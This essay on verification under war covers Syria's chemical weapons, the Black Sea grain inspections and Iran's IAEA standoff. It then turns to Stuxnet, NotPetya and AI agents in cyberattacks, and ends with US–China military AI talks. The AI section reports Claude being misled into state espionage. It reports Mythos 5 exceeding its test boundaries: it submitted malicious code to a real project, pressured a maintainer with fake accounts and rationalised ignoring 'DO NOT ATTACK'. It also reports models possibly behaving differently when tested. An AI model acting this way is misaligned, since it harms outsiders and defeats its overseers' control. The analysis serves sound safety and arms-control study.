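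No international mission had ever removed an entire declared arsenal of this kind from a country in a civil war. Syria had declared more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes that Ban had expected, which made its list look credible. In June 2014 an OPCW official, quoted by Sentinel Colorado, said the list was close to outside experts' estimates, but that he could not say Syria had no chemical weapons left.

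### What Assad had kept

Syria still had some chemical weapons, and its forces used them. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* summarises the OPCW's later findings that Assad's forces used both sarin and chlorine during the war and that the Islamic State group used sulphur mustard. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had identified the perpetrators in seven cases.

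Sarin and chlorine posed different problems for the inspectors. Assad had promised to give up all his sarin and the means of making it, so every later sarin attack showed that he had hidden some or made more. But chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that waterworks use to disinfect water. It counts as a chemical weapon only when somebody uses it as one or intends to. No mission could have removed it from Syria, and even an honest declaration in 2013 would not have prevented the chlorine attacks.

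Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW believes there are about 100 more. Some of the munitions resembled those used at Ghouta in 2013 and in two towns in 2017, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information.

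Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that the members of the Convention restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. According to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), this was the first such destruction since 2014.

The search continues. Inspectors found more suspected production equipment in early November, and the Syrian government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Defence24 counts as unresolved 19 of the 26 questions that the OPCW has raised about Syria's original declaration since 2014.

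The inspectors of 2013 had a legal right to enter any building in Syria, but this was of limited use because they did not know which buildings to enter, and most of the people who knew worked for Assad. In nine months the mission still removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad's forces could have used or the Islamic State could have captured, but it failed to establish whether Syria had given up everything.

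### How enemies inspected grain ships together

In the Black Sea, Russia and Ukraine inspected ships themselves. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian fleet blockaded Ukraine's ports, and Ukraine mined the approaches. Tens of millions of tonnes of grain could not leave, and world food prices reached a record. Ukraine needed the income from its grain. Russia wanted help exporting its own food and fertiliser, and assurance that ships collecting grain were not bringing in weapons.

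Russia and Ukraine reached a grain export agreement on 22 July 2022. Ukraine refused to sign the same document as Russia, so each signed separately with Turkey and the UN, according to DW's *Ukraine, Russia sign grain export deal* (2022). Duvar English's *Ukraine, Russia sign deal in Istanbul to reopen grain export ports* reports that their representatives declined to sit at the same table and avoided shaking hands. The text nevertheless names Russia, Turkey and Ukraine as its parties. The copy held by PA-X, a database of peace agreements, is the one Ukraine signed. In a separate three-year memorandum, UN officials promised to help Russia with its exports.

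In the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, the parties promised not to attack the ships or port facilities involved. They set up a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, to which Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN each sent a senior official and staff. Every inspection team had members from all four. The agreement, barely two pages long, ran for 120 days at a time, and any party could end it by giving notice.

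The Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* set out each step of a voyage:

1. Ukrainian officials sent the centre a list of the ships they expected.
2. The empty ship anchored near Istanbul. A joint team boarded it and checked that it carried no cargo and no unauthorised people.
3. The team reported its result to the centre, which approved or refused the voyage.
4. The centre told all parties when the ship would sail. Their representatives passed this on to their own armed forces and confirmed that every unit in the area knew.
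5. The ship crossed the high seas in a corridor 111 nautical miles long and 3 wide, with its tracking transmitter switched on. Warships, military aircraft and drones had to stay at least 10 nautical miles away.
6. After loading, the ship returned by the same route. A joint team inspected it again and checked that it carried only grain, other food or fertiliser.

A ship could lose its clearance if it left the corridor, met another ship on the way, turned off its transmitter or gave false information about its crew or cargo. Some UN inspectors came from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, whose staff have experience dealing with smuggling (UNODC, 2022).

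This design kept the inspectors away from nearly all military secrets. They boarded civilian ships in Turkish waters, and no Russian inspector entered a Ukrainian port. Ukraine kept full authority over its coastal waters. Russia learned when the ships would sail, but it could have tracked most of them by their transmitters without the inspections.

The arrangement survived a Russian missile strike on the port of Odesa the day after the signing. It also survived the autumn, when Russia suspended its participation for a few days after a drone attack on its fleet in Crimea. In almost a year, ships made 1,003 voyages from the three ports and carried 32.8 million tonnes of food, more than half of it corn, to 45 countries, according to an update by the United Nations (2023).

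### Why the grain deal slowed down and ended

The centre worked by consensus, so any party could slow it down without breaking a rule. In October 2022 the teams averaged a record 11 inspections a day. The 2023 figures below come from the UN's update.

| Month in 2023 | Inspections completed per day | Food exported (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| March | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| April | 4.0 | 2.8 |
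| May | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| June | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July, to the 14th | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The average inspection also became longer, rising from 2 hours and 12 minutes in February to 4 hours and 12 minutes in July, but this cannot explain the decline. The centre had three inspection teams in March, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Ukraine*. If it kept that number, each team spent just under four hours a day on board ships in February and about one hour a day in July. The teams had time to inspect more ships, but the parties had stopped approving them. The centre approved none after 27 June, although 29 had applied.

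Lloyd's List's *Black Sea Grain Initiative facing ongoing disruption* reported that Ukraine accused Russia of obstructing both registration and inspection. The UN could not order more inspections because, as UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) explains, all parties had to agree on the pace. Ukraine's accusation fits what happened at Yuzhny, the port where a pipeline for Russian ammonia ends. From 29 April, no ship received permission to sail there. Russia wanted the pipeline reopened, and the agreement allowed ammonia exports, but none took place.

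On 17 July 2023 Russia refused to extend the deal. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023), the ministry complained that most of the food had gone to richer countries and that sanctions still hindered Russian exports. It also wanted Russia's state agricultural bank reconnected to SWIFT, the international payments system. It blamed Ukraine for the June explosion that damaged the ammonia pipeline, and accused it of attacking Russian targets under cover of the corridor.

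The complaint about richer countries is partly true, since they received 90% of the corn and 60% of the wheat. But the agreement did not specify where the food should go, and the UN found that the poorest countries received about the same share as before the war. The ministry mentioned no case of inspectors finding weapons on a ship. As far as the public record shows, the limit that the teams were checking was not broken. Russia left because it had not received what it wanted in return, and probably also because it wanted to use the blockade as pressure again.

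Ukraine then opened its own route along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, with military protection and without Russian inspectors. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that almost 100 million tonnes of cargo of all kinds passed through Ukraine's ports in 2024. Ukraine had accepted inspections because it could not export by sea without Russian consent. Once its own forces could protect the ships, it had little reason to accept inspections again.

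In 2025 negotiators again used separate documents, with the United States announcing one agreement with Ukraine and another with Russia. Under these agreements, Ukraine and Russia would pause attacks in the Black Sea and on each other's energy targets, though Reuters noted that the two governments still seemed to disagree widely.

### Iran before and after the bombing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, counts nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In June 2025 it knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb needs about 90%.

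On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, and the visit never happened. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

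Iran shut out the inspectors in July and later readmitted them on its own terms. In December they could visit only sites that had not been attacked, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said in an interview reported by Radio Farda (2025). Iranian officials said the bombed sites were too dangerous to enter. Grossi replied that inspectors would have to go in to confirm this, according to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Nuclear Site Access*.

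The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites again in the 2026 war. Despite a fairly long ceasefire, in June the inspectors could still work only at places that Iran had chosen, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*.

Iranian officials say the agency helped the attackers. According to TRT World's *IAEA*, they mainly accuse it of giving Israel a justification, since the bombing began the day after the board's vote. Some Iranian politicians have gone further and accused inspectors of passing secrets to Israel. No public evidence shows that inspection data was used to choose targets, and Israel has extensive intelligence of its own in Iran.

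Grossi replied that Iran could not remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ignore its obligations. He refused to accept that "since there was a war you are in a different category". But the agency acknowledged in its November report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation.

Iran's two accusations need different remedies. If inspectors leak secrets, a government can demand better screening or information barriers. These measures would not address the accusation that the agency's finding helped justify an attack, because the agency was supposed to publish that finding. An inspector who reports a violation gives the other side a reason to act. In peacetime that usually means sanctions or negotiations, but an enemy already preparing an attack may treat the report as justification.

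Iran also has a practical reason to keep the inspectors away. The agency reports to its member states, including the United States and Israel, which have bombed Iranian nuclear sites in two wars. If Iran shows inspectors where the uranium is now, both countries will probably find out. This is an unusually severe case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. Secrecy is dangerous for Iran too, since its enemies may assume the worst and attack again, much as American officials took Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s as a sign of guilt.

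In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other facility. The same month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a report dated 13 November, Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. On 18 November Grossi said that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The agency had been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it to a weapon.

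### Why some inspections worked better than others

| | Syria | Black Sea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Russia and the United States both wanted the chemicals gone. Assad wanted to avoid American air strikes. | Ukraine wanted to sell grain, and Russia wanted to sell food and fertiliser. | Very little. The attackers want to find the uranium, and Iran wants to protect it from them. |
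| Outside pressure | A threat of air strikes, which Assad could avoid by complying | High food prices, and mediation by Turkey and the UN | Referral to the Security Council, after two bombing campaigns |
| Neutral host | Cyprus for the support base, but the inspections took place in Syria | Turkey, for the centre and all inspections | None |
| Could inspectors count the object? | The declared chemicals, but not the hidden ones | Yes, because every ship had to stop near Istanbul | Until June 2025, but not since |

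Pressure worked in Syria because Assad could prevent the air strikes by admitting the inspectors. Iran had already been attacked, and it could not be sure that admitting inspectors would prevent more attacks. The United States bombed Iran while the country was still accepting some inspections, which has probably made other governments more doubtful that inspections will protect them. Even the Syrian case does not show that threats are a good basis for arms control, because Assad did only what he needed to remove the threat and kept some of his weapons.

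A neutral host was most useful in the Black Sea, because the ships could come to the inspectors in Turkey. In Iran, inspectors had to go to the underground plants, and in Syria they had to cross a war zone to reach the chemicals before these could leave the country. Shared interest mattered in all three cases but could disappear quickly, as Russia's interest in the grain deal did in less than a year.

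### Inspecting software that can be copied

The destruction of 1,300 tonnes of Syria's chemicals was a real loss to Assad, since replacing them would have required factories, ingredients and time. The two neighbouring states at war could invite inspectors to watch them erase their attack programs and lose nothing, because each could have kept a hidden copy. The weapons Assad hid at least left bombs, equipment and buildings for inspectors to find later. A ban on possessing a particular attack program would therefore be even harder to verify than the ban on sarin.

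Ordinary AI models could pose the same problem as the chlorine used in the attacks. An army could give up every program it built for attacking power grids and then use a commercial model to write software that attacks them. As with chlorine, the army would break the agreement only by using the model for an attack, not by having it.

The Black Sea grain deal offers a better model because its inspectors examined ships that both sides had promised not to attack, rather than weapons. The neighbouring states could protect hospitals similarly. Each would give a centre in a neutral country a list of the equipment that controls its hospitals' power supply. Engineers from both states and the host country would check that the equipment served hospitals and not a barracks. Officers at the centre would pass the network addresses to their own cyber units with orders not to enter that equipment, just as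 the officers in Istanbul told their forces about each ship. If a hospital lost power, a joint team would examine the equipment for attack code.

This arrangement would restrict where a program may go, so nobody would have to count copies. The attack program could stay secret. But the register would be a list of targets, and a state that expected the agreement to collapse might not want to hand it over. Each side could begin with a few hospitals and add more if nobody attacked them. The engineers would also have to separate hospital lines from military ones, which would take money and time. The joint team might find the attack code but be unable to tell who had sent it.

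The centre would need a rule against delays like those that weakened the grain deal. For example, a hospital could count as registered after ten days unless one side raised a specific objection. Either government could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly.

**Iran.** A long gap in monitoring does more damage when inspectors are tracking software rather than uranium. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its bombed sites. If inspectors return and find about 440 kilograms of uranium, they may be able to account for most of the missing months. After an 18-month gap, they could not reconstruct what an army had done with a program, because it can make a thousand copies overnight or train a better version in a few weeks.

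War is likely to interrupt any monitoring, because bombs, power cuts and frightened officials can keep inspectors out. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency now disagree about what the existing inspection rules require after an attack. Belligerents who agreed to a limit on AI could settle this beforehand, for example by allowing a site to close to inspectors for a fixed number of days after a strike. They could also let the host country hold the inspectors' findings before passing them on, so that an attacker could not use them to choose the next target. A delay would suit a register of hospital equipment, which changes slowly. It would be much less useful for a limit on attack software, which an army could replace before the enemy had read the report.

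## Cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets

Warring states may want to limit attack software, even without inspectors, if it could spread back and damage their own side. That risk depends heavily on the software's design, as two military programs that predate AI agents illustrate. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, contained several limits and did little harm elsewhere. NotPetya, which Russia's military aimed at Ukraine in 2017, destroyed data at companies around the world, including some in Russia.

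### The limits built into Stuxnet

Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. The program copied itself from computer to computer, mainly on USB memory sticks, and looked for Siemens software that controls industrial equipment. If it did not find that software, it stayed inactive. Each infected computer could pass it on to at most three others. A Symantec engineer explains in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the program checks the computer's date when it starts and, after 24 June 2012, no longer copies itself to memory sticks. The rest of the code still runs.

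These limits did not keep Stuxnet inside Iran's nuclear plants. The Weekly Standard's *Stuxnet Deactivates Itself, Iranians Crow* (2012) mentions more than 130,000 infected computers. The cap of three copies per computer could not prevent this, because one computer can infect 3 more, which can infect 9, then 27, and the total can pass 130,000 in the eleventh round. The stop date came too late to matter much. According to Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, the first known version had been spreading since June 2009, and by 2012 defenders had isolated the program on all but a few hundred machines. The check for Siemens software protected everyone else by limiting the damage, but it did not limit the spread.

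No agreement required Stuxnet's designers to limit it. They had a selfish reason to do so, because a program that harms nobody outside its target is harder to notice. The cutoff date may also have been routine. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought the attackers probably planned to have retired or replaced Stuxnet by then. Iran learned about the limits only after analysts had taken the program apart, so the limits could not have reassured it beforehand.

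### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya entered Ukrainian computers through software that people there need to file tax returns, according to *NotPetya*, a database entry by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. It imitated ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its victims could not recover anything by paying. Fortune (2018) reports that it hit radiation monitors at Chernobyl and spread to the rest of Europe, the United States, Australia and Russia. Its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft and an Argentine port.

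Estimates of the damage from NotPetya differ by a factor of eight, largely because they count different things. The security firm Cybereason added up the losses that companies had reported in 2017 and reached $1.2 billion. CFR, which cites this figure, expected the real cost to be much higher, particularly for businesses in countries bordering Russia. Six of the largest victims eventually put their combined losses at about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated $10 billion worldwide and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" in a statement reprinted by The Cipher Brief.

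The security firm ESET calculated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). This figure probably doesn't measure financial losses, because the remaining 20% of $10 billion would be $2 billion, which is less than those six companies lost.

Russia denied responsibility and pointed to its own infected computers. Those are weak evidence of innocence, since a program that spreads by itself can easily reach the country that made it. None of the six companies is Russian, and the damage in Russia was probably too small to deter it from doing the same again. The consequences for Russia were mostly political. Seven governments publicly blamed it, and the United States imposed sanctions on Russian organisations in June 2018.

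The United States had unintentionally contributed to the attack. NotPetya used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the American National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use until hackers leaked it in April 2017, as The Washington Times (2018) notes. Two months later, the flaw helped the Russian weapon spread to American companies.

### What AI agents add

Stuxnet and NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, which makes it more useful to an attacker and harder to confine.

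In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The operators had told Claude that it was testing defences for a legitimate security firm. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic did not report that the campaign spread beyond the chosen targets, but an agent that makes such errors about what it has stolen could also mistake a hospital's computer for part of its target.

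In July 2026 an AI agent went beyond its target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem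 because of unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out that the testers had not told the models to avoid the internet. The agent might therefore simply have misunderstood the boundaries. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They returned Mythos 5 to a simulation of the moment before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

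An army would run many agents, so a limit that fails 12% of the time would likely lead to a forbidden attack. If each of ten independent runs had a 12% chance of one, the chance of at least one would be about 72%. The true rate is uncertain, because 25 samples are few and an order in the operator's own instructions might work better than one in a summary.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was also an AI agent, although human programmers often use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported continuing. The same mistake would be easier to make in a war, since defenders do set up decoy computers. An agent trying to get around a list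 of protected hospitals could conclude that a hospital's computers were decoys.

Other models behaved very differently. The researchers tested eight of them in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
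| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, so it is unclear whether they are safer or only better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but when it held back, it did so mostly because of practical obstacles, not because the attack was out of bounds. An enemy therefore could not accept a good test score as proof that an agent would keep to its limits in the field.

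The owner of an agent may not know which systems the agent has entered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August. An army could likewise declare in good faith that its agents had kept to their limits, and take months to discover that they had not.

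Mythos 5 left its assigned network because it was looking for another way to finish the task. It did not copy itself as Stuxnet did, so a cap on copies would not have stopped it, and a written instruction did not reliably stop it either. Stuxnet's check for Siemens software was more dependable because it was ordinary code that ran the same way every time. Engineers could give an AI agent similar limits by placing them outside the model, for example in network equipment that allows traffic only to approved addresses. This works while the agent runs on the army's own computers, where the army can also switch it off, just as Anthropic could cut off the espionage group by closing its accounts. Once a program is copying itself through the enemy's networks, its owner can no longer restrict its traffic or switch it off.

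### When mutual limits are better for both sides

In this example, the two neighbouring states at war from the first section each have a program for attacking the other's power grid, which they can use with or without limits on its spread. The numbers below are invented and cover one month of war. If both states keep the limits, each scores 0. A state that removes them gains 10 points because its program reaches more targets, and its enemy loses 6. But every unlimited program has a probability p of running out of control, in which case each state loses 40 points, for instance because its own hospitals lose power.

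If both states remove the limits, each scores

10 − 6 − 2 × 40p = 4 − 80p

This is below zero when p is above 5%, and from that point both are better off with mutual limits. But a state that removes its limits while the enemy keeps them scores 10 − 40p, which is above zero until p reaches 25%. Removing the limits improves its score by the same amount if the enemy has already done so. With p at 10%, the scores for one of the states are:

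| | The enemy keeps its limits | The enemy removes its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **The state keeps its limits** | 0 | −10 |
| **The state removes its limits** | 6 | −4 |

Whatever the enemy does, the state scores higher without limits. The enemy faces the same choice, so both score −4 when they could have scored 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only while p is between 5% and 25%. Below 5%, neither state wants a deal. Above 25%, each would limit its program out of self-interest. The designers of Stuxnet also limited their program, whatever their reasons.

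As in Coe and Vaynman's model, fear of losing the agreement can deter both states from cheating if they are likely to catch each other. Suppose p is 10% and the deal ends for good when either state detects a violation. A state gains 6 from a month of cheating but loses 4 in every later month of the war if the deal collapses. If both states expect about ten more months of fighting, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 15%. A victim who notices an unlimited program only when it runs out of control has a 10% chance of detecting it, so the states would need another way to check. With two months left, the chance of detection would have to be 75%. If they expect peace in less than a month and a half, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating.

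The example also assumes that a runaway program harms both states equally. If one state loses only 5 from it, that state wants mutual limits only when p is above 40%, and it gains by cheating whatever p is. Russia may have been in roughly this position in 2017. Ukraine could have offered to limit its own programs in return, but it could not have made Russia much more afraid of a runaway program.

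AI could strengthen or weaken the case for a deal. It makes escapes more likely if agents ignore their instructions, as Mythos 5 did, but it also makes attacks more valuable. UK AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone doubles every few months. If AI doubled both the gain from an unlimited program and the direct harm to the enemy, the two thresholds would rise to 10% and 50%, and an 8% risk of escape would no longer justify a deal.

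Armies would also disagree about p, the probability that a program spreads beyond its target. Each side's engineers can estimate it without trusting the enemy, by running harmless versions of their own programs on a replica network and counting how often they escape. A commander who believed the risk was 2% might change his mind after seeing his own engineers measure 30%. The measured rate would be too low if AI agents recognised the test and spread less than they would in a real attack.

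### What engineers could tell the enemy

Advice on building limits that work is the least risky thing to share. Stuxnet's cap on copies would have limited its total spread if each copy had also inherited a count of the rounds of copying still allowed. With three copies per computer and four rounds, one release could infect at most 121 computers, including the first. This is a basic idea, like the principle of the permissive action link, and an army that explains it reveals nothing about its own programs.

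**Expiry dates.** An enemy who knows that a program stops spreading on 1 March can set the clocks of its important machines to 2 March, and knows how long it has to hold out. The two states could instead agree that no program may spread for more than 30 days and keep the starting dates secret, though an enemy could still stop the program by moving its clocks far enough forward. Unlike most limits on AI, an expiry date is something the enemy can check. Analysts found Stuxnet's date in eight bytes of its code, and a defender who captures a copy of a program can look for the promised date there too. But a captured copy proves nothing about versions the army has not yet released, and an AI agent that works from its owner's servers may leave no copy to examine.

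Engineers from enemy states might share a register of hospital equipment that their attack programs should spare. To keep the register from becoming a list of targets, they might exchange only a scrambled version of each network address, produced by a mathematical function that can't be reversed. An attack program would scramble the address of each machine it reached and stop if the result was in the register. But the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy could scramble them all on an ordinary computer and see which ones match. A long random marker stored on each hospital machine would not reveal where the machine is, but the defending army could put the same marker on its command posts, and the attack program would spare those too.

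A state that warns its enemy about a runaway program more or less confesses to having released it. To warn others about NotPetya, Russia would have had to give up its denial of responsibility. The warning could come through a neutral country that does not name the sender, or through a channel for reporting incidents, which has been a subject of American and Chinese talks on military AI. The recipient would still have to consider whether the warning was a trick to make it shut down its own networks.

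**Ways to recognise and stop a program** are the most useful information to share after it escapes, but the state that shares them also loses the most. The same description lets defenders find the program in command posts as well as hospitals. They would then remove every copy and repair the flaws that let it in, which might ruin other attacks that depend on those flaws. The repairs can also protect the state that shares the information if its own computers have the same flaws, as American computers did in 2017.

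The longer an attacker waits to explain how its malware works, the less it loses by doing so. In June 2012 the makers of Stuxnet could have explained all of it to Iran and lost very little, because analysts had already taken it apart, but by then the explanation would hardly have helped anyone. NotPetya spread so quickly that a description would have been useful only at the start, when Russia still had the most to lose by giving it.

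The owner could keep the method secret by building in a stop command that works only with the owner's digital signature and only on the networks it names. If the program reached the hospitals, the owner would use the command to stop the copies there, while those in military networks kept running. The enemy would have to trust the owner to send the command promptly, and might study it to learn how the program receives orders. A program can also spread by memory stick to computers with no outside connection, where the command would never arrive, so only a shutdown date set before release could stop those copies.

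If a program escaped and attacked a hospital, the enemy would want to know whether it was an accident, because the answer would affect whether it retaliates. UK AISI and Anthropic faced a similar problem under much friendlier conditions. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete records of Mythos 5's actions, a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed, and METR, an independent evaluator, got access for its own review. Two armies could let a neutral team read the full records and report only whether someone had ordered the attack. The team would still see how the program got in, so an army might refuse for fear that spies would infiltrate the team, as they did the weapons inspectors in Iraq.

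## American and Chinese talks on military AI, 2019 to 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. An attack program that escapes its owner's control would presumably count as an incident, but the two governments have yet to agree on a threshold. Experts from both countries began unofficial talks on AI in 2019, and officials began formal talks in 2024.

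### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire who gives money to Brookings, said it grew out of a conversation he had with "a very senior leader in town" a few years earlier. Forrest feared an arms race more dangerous than the nuclear one, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025).

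The participants are specialists in security and technology. In August 2024 they published their definitions of AI terms, and they have since added ten more. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the Americans wrote one glossary and the Chinese another. Negotiators can compare the two to find words that the sides understand differently, but parallel glossaries cannot settle what a word means in an agreement.

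The experts have also discussed where cooperation should begin. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposed ranking the risks of military AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua replied in the same publication that such a ranking would be a constructive start, and that two competitors can still cooperate on selected subjects. Another Tsinghua scholar, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as exercises where both sides work through the same AI accident.

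Reuters reports that the dialogue helps inform official discussions. Outsiders would struggle to trace specific wording in official statements to it, because participants in such talks brief their governments privately.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

AI scientists from China and the West have held their own meetings since 2023. The participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. They worry mainly about people losing control of advanced AI or misusing it, and less about its military use. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on red lines, under which nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Taken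 literally, the rule on cyberattacks would ban armies from developing AI for such attacks.

Later that year the group met in Venice and agreed on a fuller plan, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own government that a system stays within the red lines. An international body would set minimum standards, and countries could require compliance for access to their markets. New funds, eventually equal to a third of all spending on AI research and development, would pay for independent research on safety and verification. Part of the money would go towards methods for one state to check another's claims without seeing its secrets.

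Under this plan, Chinese companies would at first open their records to Chinese officials, and American companies to American officials. For civilian AI, this avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security. It would do little for military AI, because a government that checks its own army's software has no reason to report a violation to its enemy.

Gardels, who edits the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compares the group to the Pugwash conferences. Those conferences brought scientists from East and West together from 1957, and he credits them with influencing several arms treaties. The comparison is generous so far. Governments have since taken up incident reporting, one of the Venice recommendations, but security experts were also asking for it.

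### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with Sisson. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, they published American and Chinese proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They worry that an AI system could interfere with a country's nuclear command network and leave that country minutes to decide whether a government ordered the interference. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarizes the main points.

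Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one, both governments could agree to the same wording and still allow their software very different degrees of autonomy.

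Sisson's rule limits who may start an attack, but it would still let an officer order an AI system to cut off a hospital's power. Jiang's protections might prevent that, depending on their wording. Human control would also be hard to define. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people picked the targets but the AI did most of the work, and governments could disagree about whether that counts as human control.

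Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI reacted automatically to suspicious activity, the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack. A caller could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But the two militaries already have a crisis line, and Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on it when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

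Even if someone answers, a call may reveal little about whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials consider the two equally likely. They believe the other government would call after 90% of accidents, but would also call and claim an accident after 60% of attacks. A call then raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%. Silence lowers it to 20%, even though the owner may not yet have noticed that its agent has escaped.

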